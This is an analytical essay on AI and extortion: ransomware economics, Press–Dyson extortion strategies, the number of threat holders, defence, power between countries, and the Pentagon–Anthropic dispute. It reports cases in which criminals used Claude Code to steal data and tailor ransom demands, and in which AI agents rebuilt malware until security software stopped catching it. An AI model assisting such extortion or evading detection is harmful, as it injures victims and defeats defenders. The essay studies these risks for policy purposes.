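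A victim who could prove in advance that they would never pay would be fairly safe, because harming them would not in itself gain the extortioner anything. Laws against paying ransoms are meant to commit every victim to refusing. These laws are hard on a hospital that has already lost its records, and gangs can respond by ruining a few victims as an example, so the policy works only if most victims comply.

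### Why the threat costs less than the harm

For the extortioner, a threat is worth making if the amount demanded, multiplied by the chance that the victim pays, outweighs the expense and risks of making it, including prison.

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until they pay, though many gangs now just steal the files. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that 28 per cent of victims paid in 2025 and that the median payment was $59,565, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Multiplying the two gives a break-even cost of roughly $16,700 for an attack on a typical victim. Criminals can buy access to a victim's network from other criminals for an average of $439, down from about $1,400 in 2023.

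The harm can be far larger than either sum. One attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage. It was among the worst attacks of the year, and nobody has published what it cost to carry out, so a ratio of damage to cost would mean little. But the attackers plainly needed far less than $2.5 billion to cause it. By contrast, someone seeking influence legitimately usually has to give up something close to what that influence is worth to the person granting it.

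A successful threat also doesn't have to be carried out, so an extortioner can threaten many people with one weapon. A gunman with a single bullet can hold back ten people by promising to shoot whoever moves first. If all ten moved together, he could shoot only one, but nobody wants to go first. A government or trade association can remove much of this advantage by getting potential victims to refuse together, whether the country has one AI developer or many.

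### What AI adds

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a whole criminal team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it. The *Threat Intelligence Report* puts the demands at between $75,000 and $500,000, with some higher, but doesn't give the amounts paid, if any.

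In that case Claude also studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand. Tailored demands make extortion more profitable. Suppose one victim would pay at most $100,000 and another at most $500,000. A criminal who has to demand the same sum from both makes the most by asking for $500,000, which only one will pay. Setting a separate demand for each victim raises the total to $600,000.

Cheap research also makes more people worth threatening. If finding out what would hurt someone takes $10,000 of a specialist's time, it isn't worth extorting a person who can pay only $2,000. If AI can do the research for $50, many private citizens, local journalists and town councillors become possible targets. Most of them have no security staff, and a councillor can give an extortioner things that are hard to buy.

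AI could make extortion threats more or less credible. An extortioner could set up a system to release stolen files automatically unless a payment arrives, which would remove the victim's hope that the threat is a bluff. AI can also write a demand that shows detailed knowledge of the victim's affairs. But AI doesn't help a criminal prove that no copies remain after payment. And if anyone can fake an embarrassing recording, a person threatened with a real one can call it a fake, so publication would harm them less and they wouldn't pay as much to prevent it.

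A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, ran some of them. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. At an energy company, the criminals claimed they could control the current in car chargers at customers' homes. Another criminal asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim.

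One case in the same report involved no ransom but is more relevant to political power. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records from a platform for political campaigns, including users' political opinions. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the activist threatened anyone, but records like these would make it easy to write threats against some of the users.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it sees only what people do with its own models. Other evidence on how much extortionists use AI is weak. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* described a survey in which 84 per cent of ransomware victims said their attackers had used AI, but victims often cannot tell. According to SC Media's summary, Proofpoint's data suggest that criminals use AI mainly in the early stages of an attack, to choose targets and write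 convincing emails.

### More attacks, but not more money

Total extortion payments aren't rising so far, though they should be if AI had made extortion much more lucrative. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more of them, compared with a final figure of $892 million for 2024. Claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent over the same period, so the average attack brought in about a third less.

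Official figures also point to a peak in 2023. Ransomware payments reported to the US Treasury's financial crime agency totalled $1.1 billion that year and fell in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). Attacks have kept increasing since. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counted 6,256 victims named on gangs' websites in the first half of 2026, 45 per cent more than a year earlier.

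The share of victims who pay is less certain than the total. Proofpoint puts it at 54 per cent worldwide, nearly double Chainalysis's figure, probably because they count different groups of victims. Payments have also become more uneven in size. Among Coveware's clients, the average payment jumped to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median halved to $150,000. A few very large payments caused most of the gap. Many of these came from law firms after a gang threatened to publish their clients' secrets.

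Ransomware payments in 2025 totaled about a twentieth of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026. By that measure, criminal extortion has barely changed the distribution of wealth, let alone of power. But the total excludes the damage to victims who refused to pay. It also excludes any vote that a legislator changed out of fear, because neither side would report it.

### Can one player force an unfair split?

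A ransomware attacker and its victim usually deal with each other once, but a developer and its customers, or a government and its citizens, do so repeatedly. Game theorists study such relationships with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each scores 3. If neither does, each scores 1. If only one does, that player scores 0 and the other 5.

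Press and Dyson (2012) proved in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that simple strategies can force an unfair share out of a capable opponent, which most researchers had for decades assumed was impossible. For example, a player can cooperate with probability 11/13 after a round in which both players cooperated, 1/2 if only she did, 7/26 if only her opponent did, and 0 if neither did. Over many rounds, her average score will then exceed 1 by three times as much as her opponent's does, however the opponent plays.

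The proof uses the fact that a game like this settles into a stable mix of the four possible outcomes. Press and Dyson wrote a weighted sum of the two players' average scores as a fraction with a determinant on top. A determinant is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. One column of this grid depends only on the first player's probabilities, and another holds the payoffs. If she chooses her probabilities so that the two columns match, the determinant is zero, which fixes the relation between the two scores. Her opponent can't change that relation because his choices appear only in a different column.

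The opponent can still choose how much there is to divide. His own score is highest when he always cooperates, so he does best by giving her what she wants:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's score | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
| Limit as the factor grows | 4.33 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the victim gets no more than if nobody ever cooperated, and so has no reason to go along with the extortion. An extortioner who wants the arrangement to last must leave the victim with more than that.

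A victim who realises that the extortioner could change her strategy can also refuse to cooperate, which hurts both of them, and hope that she settles for less. Press and Dyson point out that this is useless if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch". A person who leaves an AI system to carry out a threat and can't call it back would be in the same position, which is one way automation could make threats harder to resist.

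Extortion does worse when players can copy whoever is doing well. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. As extortioners become common they meet one another more often, and two extortioners score only what they would if neither ever cooperated. With the values used in the simulation, extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) also found that extortionate strategies evolve into less coercive ones, unless their players can recognise each other and treat only outsiders harshly. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that generous strategies, which forgive an opponent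 who fails to cooperate, win in all but the smallest populations.

This doesn't mean that extortion would die out in a country with more than ten AI developers. The model's ten players meet at random and copy one another's strategies, and nothing in the model corresponds to a company with chips and customers. Results in this field also depend a lot on the set-up. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of setting.

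Another of Hilbe and colleagues' results is more relevant to the question of one developer or many. They simulated two separate groups, such as rulers and subjects, that played only against each other, so extortioners in the same group never met. The group that adapted more slowly learned to extort the other, because the faster group kept adjusting to whatever it faced. In one simulation, the slower group ended up with more than 90 per cent of the gains from cooperation.

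A sole national supplier of AI and its users would resemble those two groups, with the supplier as the slow, stubborn side. But unlike the players in the simulation, real customers with several developers to choose from can leave. This is an argument from analogy, and in practice it mostly repeats the old point about monopoly, but it suggests that being able to leave protects people better than responding cleverly.

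### How many people could make a grave threat

The argument that more developers means more danger starts from a simple calculation. Suppose N people or organisations hold an ability that would let them make a grave threat, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such threat is 1 − 0.99ᴺ:

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
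|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.99% |

Developers aren't the main holders. The criminals in Anthropic's reports were customers, or thieves using customers' accounts, and none of them had to train a frontier model. Merging five developers into one would cut the yearly chance from about 5 per cent to 1 only if developers were the only holders.

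If a million customers each have a one-in-a-million chance of making a grave threat in a year when nothing stops them, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent, whether they all buy from one developer or are spread over five. If safeguards stop nine in ten threats, the chance falls to under 10 per cent, regardless of the number of developers. The number of developers matters when their safeguards differ. If four developers stop nine in ten threats and the fifth stops only half, would-be extortioners will go to the fifth, and the chance rises to 39 per cent. A legal minimum for safeguards would fix this without merging the developers, though it would mean heavier regulation.

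Safeguards appear to help. In the cases Anthropic described in September 2026, the only misuse it found of its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The criminals used its weaker models instead. Some used stolen access keys, and one activist's campaign ran on them for a month. Another criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

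Safeguards do little once people can run a model on their own machines. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that smaller, hidden and open-weight models will give many more people access to dangerous abilities. He cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, matching the best model of 2024 might cost as much as a family car by 2029. He wrote before most of the progress of the past two years, and he warns that the trend could stall. If it continues, more people will gain any particular ability for years after more advanced models appear, whatever happens to the companies that first developed it.

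A national project would reduce N a lot only if it also restricted who could use its models and kept others from publishing comparable ones. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, merging one country's developers would mostly just delay wider access by some months. Companies can also delay access, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, but light-touch regulation wouldn't require them to.

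The calculation also treats all threats as equal. Suppose 100 small groups can each do 1 unit of harm, one national project can do 1,000, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a threat in a given year. On average, the small groups together would threaten 1 unit of harm a year, and the project would threaten 10. These numbers are invented, and a project under good legal control might be far less likely to make a threat, but the example shows why a low N isn't automatically safer. A project's leaders could threaten whole industries or regions, and their targets would have no rival developer to turn to for help.

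### Can defence keep up?

One response to widely available dangerous abilities is to make the harms easier to prevent. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed investing heavily in technologies that protect people, such as more secure software and better protection against disease. He called this defensive acceleration. If it worked, a country could let many people have powerful AI without appointing anyone to control them all, so it suits the light-touch regime unusually well.

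Extortion's success depends on the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of causing a harm compared with the cost of preventing it. In the payment condition, defence lowers L or p₁. If good backups cut the company's possible loss from $10 million to $1 million, the most it would pay falls from $4 million to $400,000. Chainalysis credits better responses by victims as one reason fewer of them paid in 2025, along with pressure from regulators and police action against the big gangs. This is decent evidence that defence can keep up with ransomware, at least with the AI of 2025.

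But criminals can get around backups by threatening to publish files instead of locking them. Anthropic's 2026 report also describes a group of suspected Russian spies whose AI agents detected when security software had recognised one of their tools, then rebuilt the tool until the software no longer caught it. Detection used to force attackers to spend time and money on new tools, and the company now thinks AI has shifted that burden to defenders. Defenders can use the same kind of automation to find and repair weaknesses before attackers reach them, so the advantage may shift back and forth as each side gets better models.

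Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because defence would have to work against every kind of weapon, and they expect some to be far easier to use than to stop. Their main example is biological weapons. A country can repair software in days and distribute the fix almost for free, but it can't do that with people's immune systems. They add that threats of retaliation won't deter terrorists who are willing to die. They accept that defensive technology could still reduce some risks.

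Their objection is stronger against the claim that defensive acceleration is a complete answer to catastrophe than against the claim that it is an answer to extortion. Unlike a terrorist who wants to die in an attack, an extortioner is bargaining for something and wants to live to enjoy it, and a contagious disease could kill the extortioner's own family. An extortioner would also find it hard to prove they have such a weapon without giving the police a good idea of where to look.

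The payment condition shows why that isn't fully reassuring. If an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage and giving in would lower its chance by 0.1 percentage points, a government could justify paying $1 billion to someone who was very probably bluffing. Paying would then attract many more bluffers. A fixed policy of refusing and investigating is better in the long run, but the first official to face a plausible threat would find it painful to follow.

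The measures that would help most against biological threats don't depend much on the number of AI developers. Barnett and Scher mention monitoring orders for synthetic DNA, which they think could reduce some of the risk at little cost. The government could require this of companies that sell DNA without merging the companies that train AI. Private developers have little reason to pay for protection that benefits everyone, so the government would have to fund most of it whether there were many developers or one national project.

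Wider surveillance could leave a country with fewer small extortioners, but it is riskier because it could also create a very large one. Barnett and Scher suggest that AI monitors could detect dangerous activity while protecting people's privacy if their memories were regularly wiped. But if that design failed or someone changed it, whoever ran the system would have material for threatening almost anybody.

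### Who gains from extortion

Extortion today does more financial damage than it raises in ransom. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused losses nearly three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis expects to find for 2025. Ransoms mostly move money from large organisations to small gangs, and police action has broken several big gangs into many smaller ones. Gangs also have to hide, which makes it hard for them to turn ransom money into lasting authority over anyone.

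Having many extortioners even limits what each can collect. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $10 million faced one gang that would publish its files with a probability of 60 per cent if unpaid and 20 per cent if paid. If several gangs hold the same files and decide independently, paying one of them buys much less:

| Gangs with the files | Chance of publication if the company pays nobody | Chance if it pays one gang | Most that paying one is worth |
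|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 20% | $4 million |
| 2 | 84% | 68% | $1.6 million |
| 3 | 94% | 87% | $640,000 |

With three gangs, the company is much more likely to suffer the loss, but each gang can extract much less unless they agree to bargain together. The Klue case roughly resembled the second row.

An extortioner who can keep all the others away is in a far stronger position, because paying then buys safety. The sociologist Charles Tilly compared early European states to protection rackets on these grounds. A ruler who could drive off rival armed bands could charge for protection every year. With AI, the nearest equivalent would be a company with a very large lead or a national project whose leaders no longer answered to anyone. Extortion by one strong holder of AI can turn into government, while extortion by many weak ones leaves a society poorer and more frightened without putting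 anyone in charge.

An extortioner with few resources therefore has the best chance of gaining power through somebody who already has it. A blackmailer who controlled the chief executive of one of five AI companies would still face the other four. But one with compromising information about the director of a national project could gain power through the director, without having to build an AI model, raise an army or win a vote.

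## Power between countries

A country can divide its AI industry among many companies and still hold nearly all the AI power in the world. Suppose five American companies each have 18 per cent of the world's AI capability and one Chinese company has 10 per cent. The effective number of developers is about 5.8, but the effective number of countries is only 1.2. Now suppose the American companies merge into a slow national project, which lets the Chinese company catch up until the split is 60 to 40. There are now only two developers, but the effective number of countries has risen to 1.9. Power is spread more evenly between the two countries, even though a single project now holds the whole American share.

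A merger that sped up American development would concentrate power in both ways. The more likely outcome depends on how large the American lead is now and how other governments would react.

### Chips and models by country

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in the country, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, China had about two million H100-equivalents in total, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using.

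Chinese chipmakers aren't catching up with their American rivals. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The United States is also vulnerable, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes.

The gap between countries is smaller in AI models than in chips. The best closed models are American, but the best open-weight ones are Chinese and only months behind. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

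### Alarm and sabotage

Barnett and Scher describe a US national project as an attempt to control AI development worldwide unilaterally. The project would race to build AI far smarter than human experts, use it to gain an overwhelming military advantage, and use that advantage to stop other countries from building dangerous AI, perhaps while imposing American values on them. They take this plan from people who favour similar plans, such as Aschenbrenner, but they think it is unlikely to work and too dangerous to try. If it did work, one government would decide who could develop AI anywhere.

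A government could merge its developers for more modest reasons, such as protecting their models from theft. But other governments would have trouble telling why it had done so, and Barnett and Scher expect them to be alarmed whatever the reason. China might join the race or threaten to sabotage the project. They think American AI development would look more like business as usual under light regulation, so China would have less reason to do either.

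This contrast is probably weaker now than when Barnett and Scher wrote in May 2025. Eight American companies have since agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years. A Chinese official could reasonably regard the companies as part of the American war effort already. Barnett and Scher also accept that a light-touch regime, too, could end with the United States imposing its terms on everyone.

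Sabotage can keep power between states more even. If each country can disrupt the other's training runs, by hacking or by attacking data centres, neither can safely pull far ahead. Barnett and Scher think such a standoff requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing models but weak enough for rival states to see one another's progress and interfere with it. A national project with excellent security could upset this balance. China might no longer know how far the project had got, and would have to decide whether to attack before it was too late. Five companies are easier to spy on, but a saboteur would have to hold back all five, since stopping one would not stop the others.

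Nuclear weapons also give some countries a way to block others that doesn't depend on compute. Barnett and Scher think a national project could fail if even superintelligent AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence. Russia, for example, could threaten nuclear war if the United States attempted an intelligence explosion. Countries with neither nuclear weapons nor much compute could make no comparable threat.

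### Would a merger lengthen the American lead?

In their Forethought essay, Hadshar and Davidson give reasons why a merger could lengthen the American lead and reasons why it could shorten it. They don't think anyone can say which effect would be larger.

Pooled compute is the main reason to expect a longer lead from a single national project. It would give the project about 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, roughly what OpenAI would reach by itself in eleven months at its recent growth rate. A merger that delayed research by a year would cancel that gain. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic, and they think having fewer projects could reduce innovation.

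China might also merge its own developers. The table shows how this could change the compute available to each side's largest effort, in H100-equivalents. It assumes that China's two million H100-equivalents are split equally among six developers until they merge.

| Who merges | Largest American effort | Largest Chinese effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.7 million | 0.33 million | about 5 to 1 |
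| Only the United States | 6.1 million | 0.33 million | about 18 to 1 |
| Both | 6.1 million | 2 million | about 3 to 1 |

On these assumptions, the United States would gain a great deal by merging alone but lose ground if China followed. The result depends on how widely Chinese compute is spread among developers. If one Chinese developer already had half of it, the ratio would start below 2 to 1, and mergers in both countries would increase it. The American project could also take over chips that the top developers don't use. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 72 per cent of it would be about 12 million, or six times the Chinese total.

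More compute doesn't guarantee a lead if China can steal the results. A merger would make theft harder but also more tempting, and Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try earlier, before the project's defences were ready. They therefore expect a merger to protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which is among the most capable and would have the strongest motive.

China could also try to slow an American project by blockading Taiwan. This would harm China itself, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. A government that expected to be overpowered might still accept that harm.

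Hadshar and Davidson mostly discuss the lead as a matter of safety. A country far ahead can slow down and test its systems, so a longer lead could mean less racing. They add that even then, slowing down might be politically hard for a project presented to voters as a way to beat China. But a longer lead makes power less evenly spread between countries, however responsibly the leader behaves.

Trade policy could change the balance as much as a merger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would have more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the sale would more than double the computing power China had at the end of 2025. An American government could allow or forbid the sale whether the country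 had many lightly regulated developers or one national project.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might come to dominate the others without threatening anyone. In the speculative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could do this by growing until all other countries' economies were negligible by comparison.

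Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks advanced AI could change this, because a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size, and its output after t years is

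Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two countries start at 60 and 40 and don't trade or copy each other's technology. If k is 0.0005, they begin by growing at 3 and 2 per cent a year.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

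The formula gives the larger country infinite output a few months later, so physical limits would have to slow its growth before then. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all the other countries traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger and would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or a bloc of allies needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

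No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, for instance, it would have to rediscover how to build the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, it could make up the loss quickly, or it could withdraw from trade gradually so that its economy never shrank. A bloc of countries might also hesitate to leave the others behind because the bloc could later split in the same way. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and within a single country the government could prevent such a split.

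Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to invent new technology, while followers can buy it, take it apart, or train their own AI on the leader's. Stopping them would take a huge government effort. How much followers gain also depends on the number of developers. Davidson imagines American AI directing workers in German factories to build advanced robots. A single American seller could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains. If several companies competed for the work, the German firms might keep most of the gains. Either way, the robots would be in Germany. American companies would lose a lot of revenue if such sales were banned, so they would have a strong reason to fight a ban. A national project could stop selling abroad without having to persuade shareholders.

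In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a commenter argued that copying would get much harder once AI systems replaced human researchers, because there would be no people left to leak secrets or spy. Even then, rivals could still learn from the products on sale.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it worked hard to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way for this to happen is for the United States and its allies to form a bloc that shuts out authoritarian countries. A country that got far ahead might also make its lead permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

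A private company might even come to own more than the rest of the world combined. In Davidson's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, which double every month for nine months. It then has $512 trillion worth, compared with roughly $400 trillion for everyone else. He considers this unlikely, partly because the government would have to choose not to intervene, but light regulation makes that more likely.

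### Countries that buy their AI

Most countries will have neither a frontier company nor a national project, so their share of power depends on the terms on which they can buy AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few companies in a few economies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centres, which leaves everyone else dependent on them. But it adds that poorer countries can also benefit, because they can adapt existing models to local needs without spending billions to develop their own.

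Several American companies offer these countries a choice that one American project wouldn't. Suppose a foreign health service buys AI from an American developer. In any year, each developer has a 10 per cent chance of cutting it off for its own reasons, and the US government has a 5 per cent chance of banning sales to its country. The service's chance of losing access is 14.5 per cent if it can buy from only one developer, but 5.1 per cent if it can switch between three. A fourth would hardly help, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from US export rules, which apply to all of them.

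The numbers are invented, but they show why a Chinese alternative would be worth more to the health service than another American one. Open-weight models provide part of that alternative, but the World Bank points out that a country needs chips or a cloud service to run them at scale, and these mostly come from the same few powers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese-made chips have begun to run popular models, but Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that China has few to spare for export.

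The supplier's government can get its way without threatening anyone. The World Bank cites the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on genetically modified organisms, as a precedent. Countries with closer ties to the European Union tended to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States held back or never supported it. Something similar may be happening with Pax Silica, a US initiative launched in 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. The countries that have signed its declaration tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade, though some may just want a share of the investment.

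Many governments want to build their own AI, which the World Bank calls a potential development trap. Small countries miss out on economies of scale, and a national data centre still needs foreign hardware and software. Each country's costs also rise as more countries try this. The World Bank recommends that most countries buy from several suppliers, make sure the products work together, use open models and bargain as a group. Merging US developers into one project would make that advice harder to follow, though a group of countries could still bargain with that project if China offered them something comparable.

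### Could foreigners own a share?

Bostrom proposes an Open Global Investment model, in which one or more companies would develop AGI. People, funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country, could buy shares in them. The host, probably the United States, would still regulate the companies but would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares.

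By Bostrom's figures, this would be slightly fairer to the rest of the world than a national project. He estimates a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership and calculates 0.96 for a US project. Both are extremely unequal, and people in poor countries would own very little in either case. He suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf.

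Foreign investors can own much of a company without having much control over it. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while shares for founders and other key parties carry 1,000. If a company issued 990 ordinary shares and 10 of the founders' class, a foreign government that owned 200 ordinary shares would have 20 per cent of the profits but under 2 per cent of the votes. A foreign fund that bought every Anthropic share on the market would also have little control, because the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board and the founders' single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

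Votes would count for even less in a crisis. If the United States and China came close to war, Washington might order American developers to stop serving China and work for the Pentagon. Chinese shareholders could object, but the companies would have to obey the law. The government could also freeze the shares, as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves soon after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict exports and that rivals might keep building their own AI as a result. He hopes that a share of the profits would make them a little less desperate to win. He also expects rich and influential Americans who own the same shares to resist a seizure, though they might not object to one that affected only foreigners.

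He suggests stronger protections. A group of countries could hold cryptographic keys and regularly send signals that keep the company's American data centres running. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed at least four signals, any six countries could shut them down by staying silent, but no five could. This would give foreigners a real veto as long as these shutdown switches worked. But the United States would physically control the buildings and could try to remove the switches or build new data centres without them.

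The company could also put some of its data centres abroad, where the local government could seize them if the United States broke its promises. To use the company's AI, that government would need a copy of the trained model as well as the chips, and it would eventually need replacement chips, which American export rules might deny it. Even so, about 18 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. In a crisis, those countries would get more bargaining power from the chips on their own territory than from any number of shares.

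## Government control over private developers

A country that regulates AI lightly today may not do so for long. Barnett and Scher call the light-touch regime "untenable" because they expect AI to upset the balance of power between countries, help terrorists and escape its makers' control, and they find it hard to imagine governments not intervening. If they are right, the alternative to a national project now is a few years of light regulation followed by a different regime.

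### Can light regulation last?

This argument is a convincing reason to expect more government involvement, but it doesn't show that governments will merge the developers. Governments inspect airlines and approve medicines, and both industries still have competing companies. Barnett and Scher suggest three ways a light-touch regime could end. The United States could use a military lead to impose its terms on other countries, American companies could build defences that make hostile AI much less dangerous, or countries could agree to monitor one another's AI. Private developers could stay separate in all three. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) accepts that concentrated power may be the default, but denies that smarter AI means only the government and a few labs should have it.

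Even if neither arrangement is permanent, the starting point can matter. Suppose a country with several developers has a 20 per cent chance of merging them in any year, and a country with a single project has a 5 per cent chance of splitting it up. The table shows the chance that the country has several developers in later years.

| Years from now | If it starts with several | If it starts with one |
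|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 3 | 54% | 12% |
| 5 | 39% | 15% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |

With these invented numbers, the choice matters enormously at first but hardly at all after ten years. So even if light regulation is bound to end, it could still determine who holds power during the years when AI advances fastest.

In the table, a merger in year four is no worse than a merger today, which may be wrong. A government that takes over its AI companies during a crisis will have little time to set up an independent board or a strong committee in Congress. Anyone confident that a merger is coming has good reason to design checks on the combined project now, and perhaps some reason to favor an early merger.

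### How a government can control a company it doesn't own

The simplest way for a government to control private developers is to be a large customer. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that dislikes such a clause can turn down the contract and lose only that customer.

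The government can use emergency law to compel developers that refuse its requests. Hegseth threatened in February to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions. It is uncertain whether the courts would have let him.

Export rules give a government influence over a company's foreign sales, which may be worth more than its federal contracts. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences.

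A government that reviews models before release learns early what they can do. If the review is compulsory, the government also controls the launch date. A three-month delay could erase a developer's lead over a rival three months behind.

The harshest method is to exclude a supplier. Under a 2010 law, the defence secretary can bar a company from sensitive military systems if an adversary might use its products to sabotage them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The law gives the secretary no power over what other agencies buy or over contractors' unrelated business.

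### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic had good relations until late 2025. The Pentagon had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not seen these terms as a security risk.

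That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable. He also said he had many other vendors, who would never hold a veto over his department. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to all lawful uses. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which treated it as too dangerous to use, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which treated it as essential.

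Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began removing Claude within days.

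OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems that night, as Kahn (2026) reported. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*.

It would have been ordinary trade for the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic, but the ban on contractors using Claude went much further. Taking Claude away from a tank maker's accountants doesn't make its tanks any safer, so the ban would mainly have punished Anthropic for refusing, which comes close to extortion.

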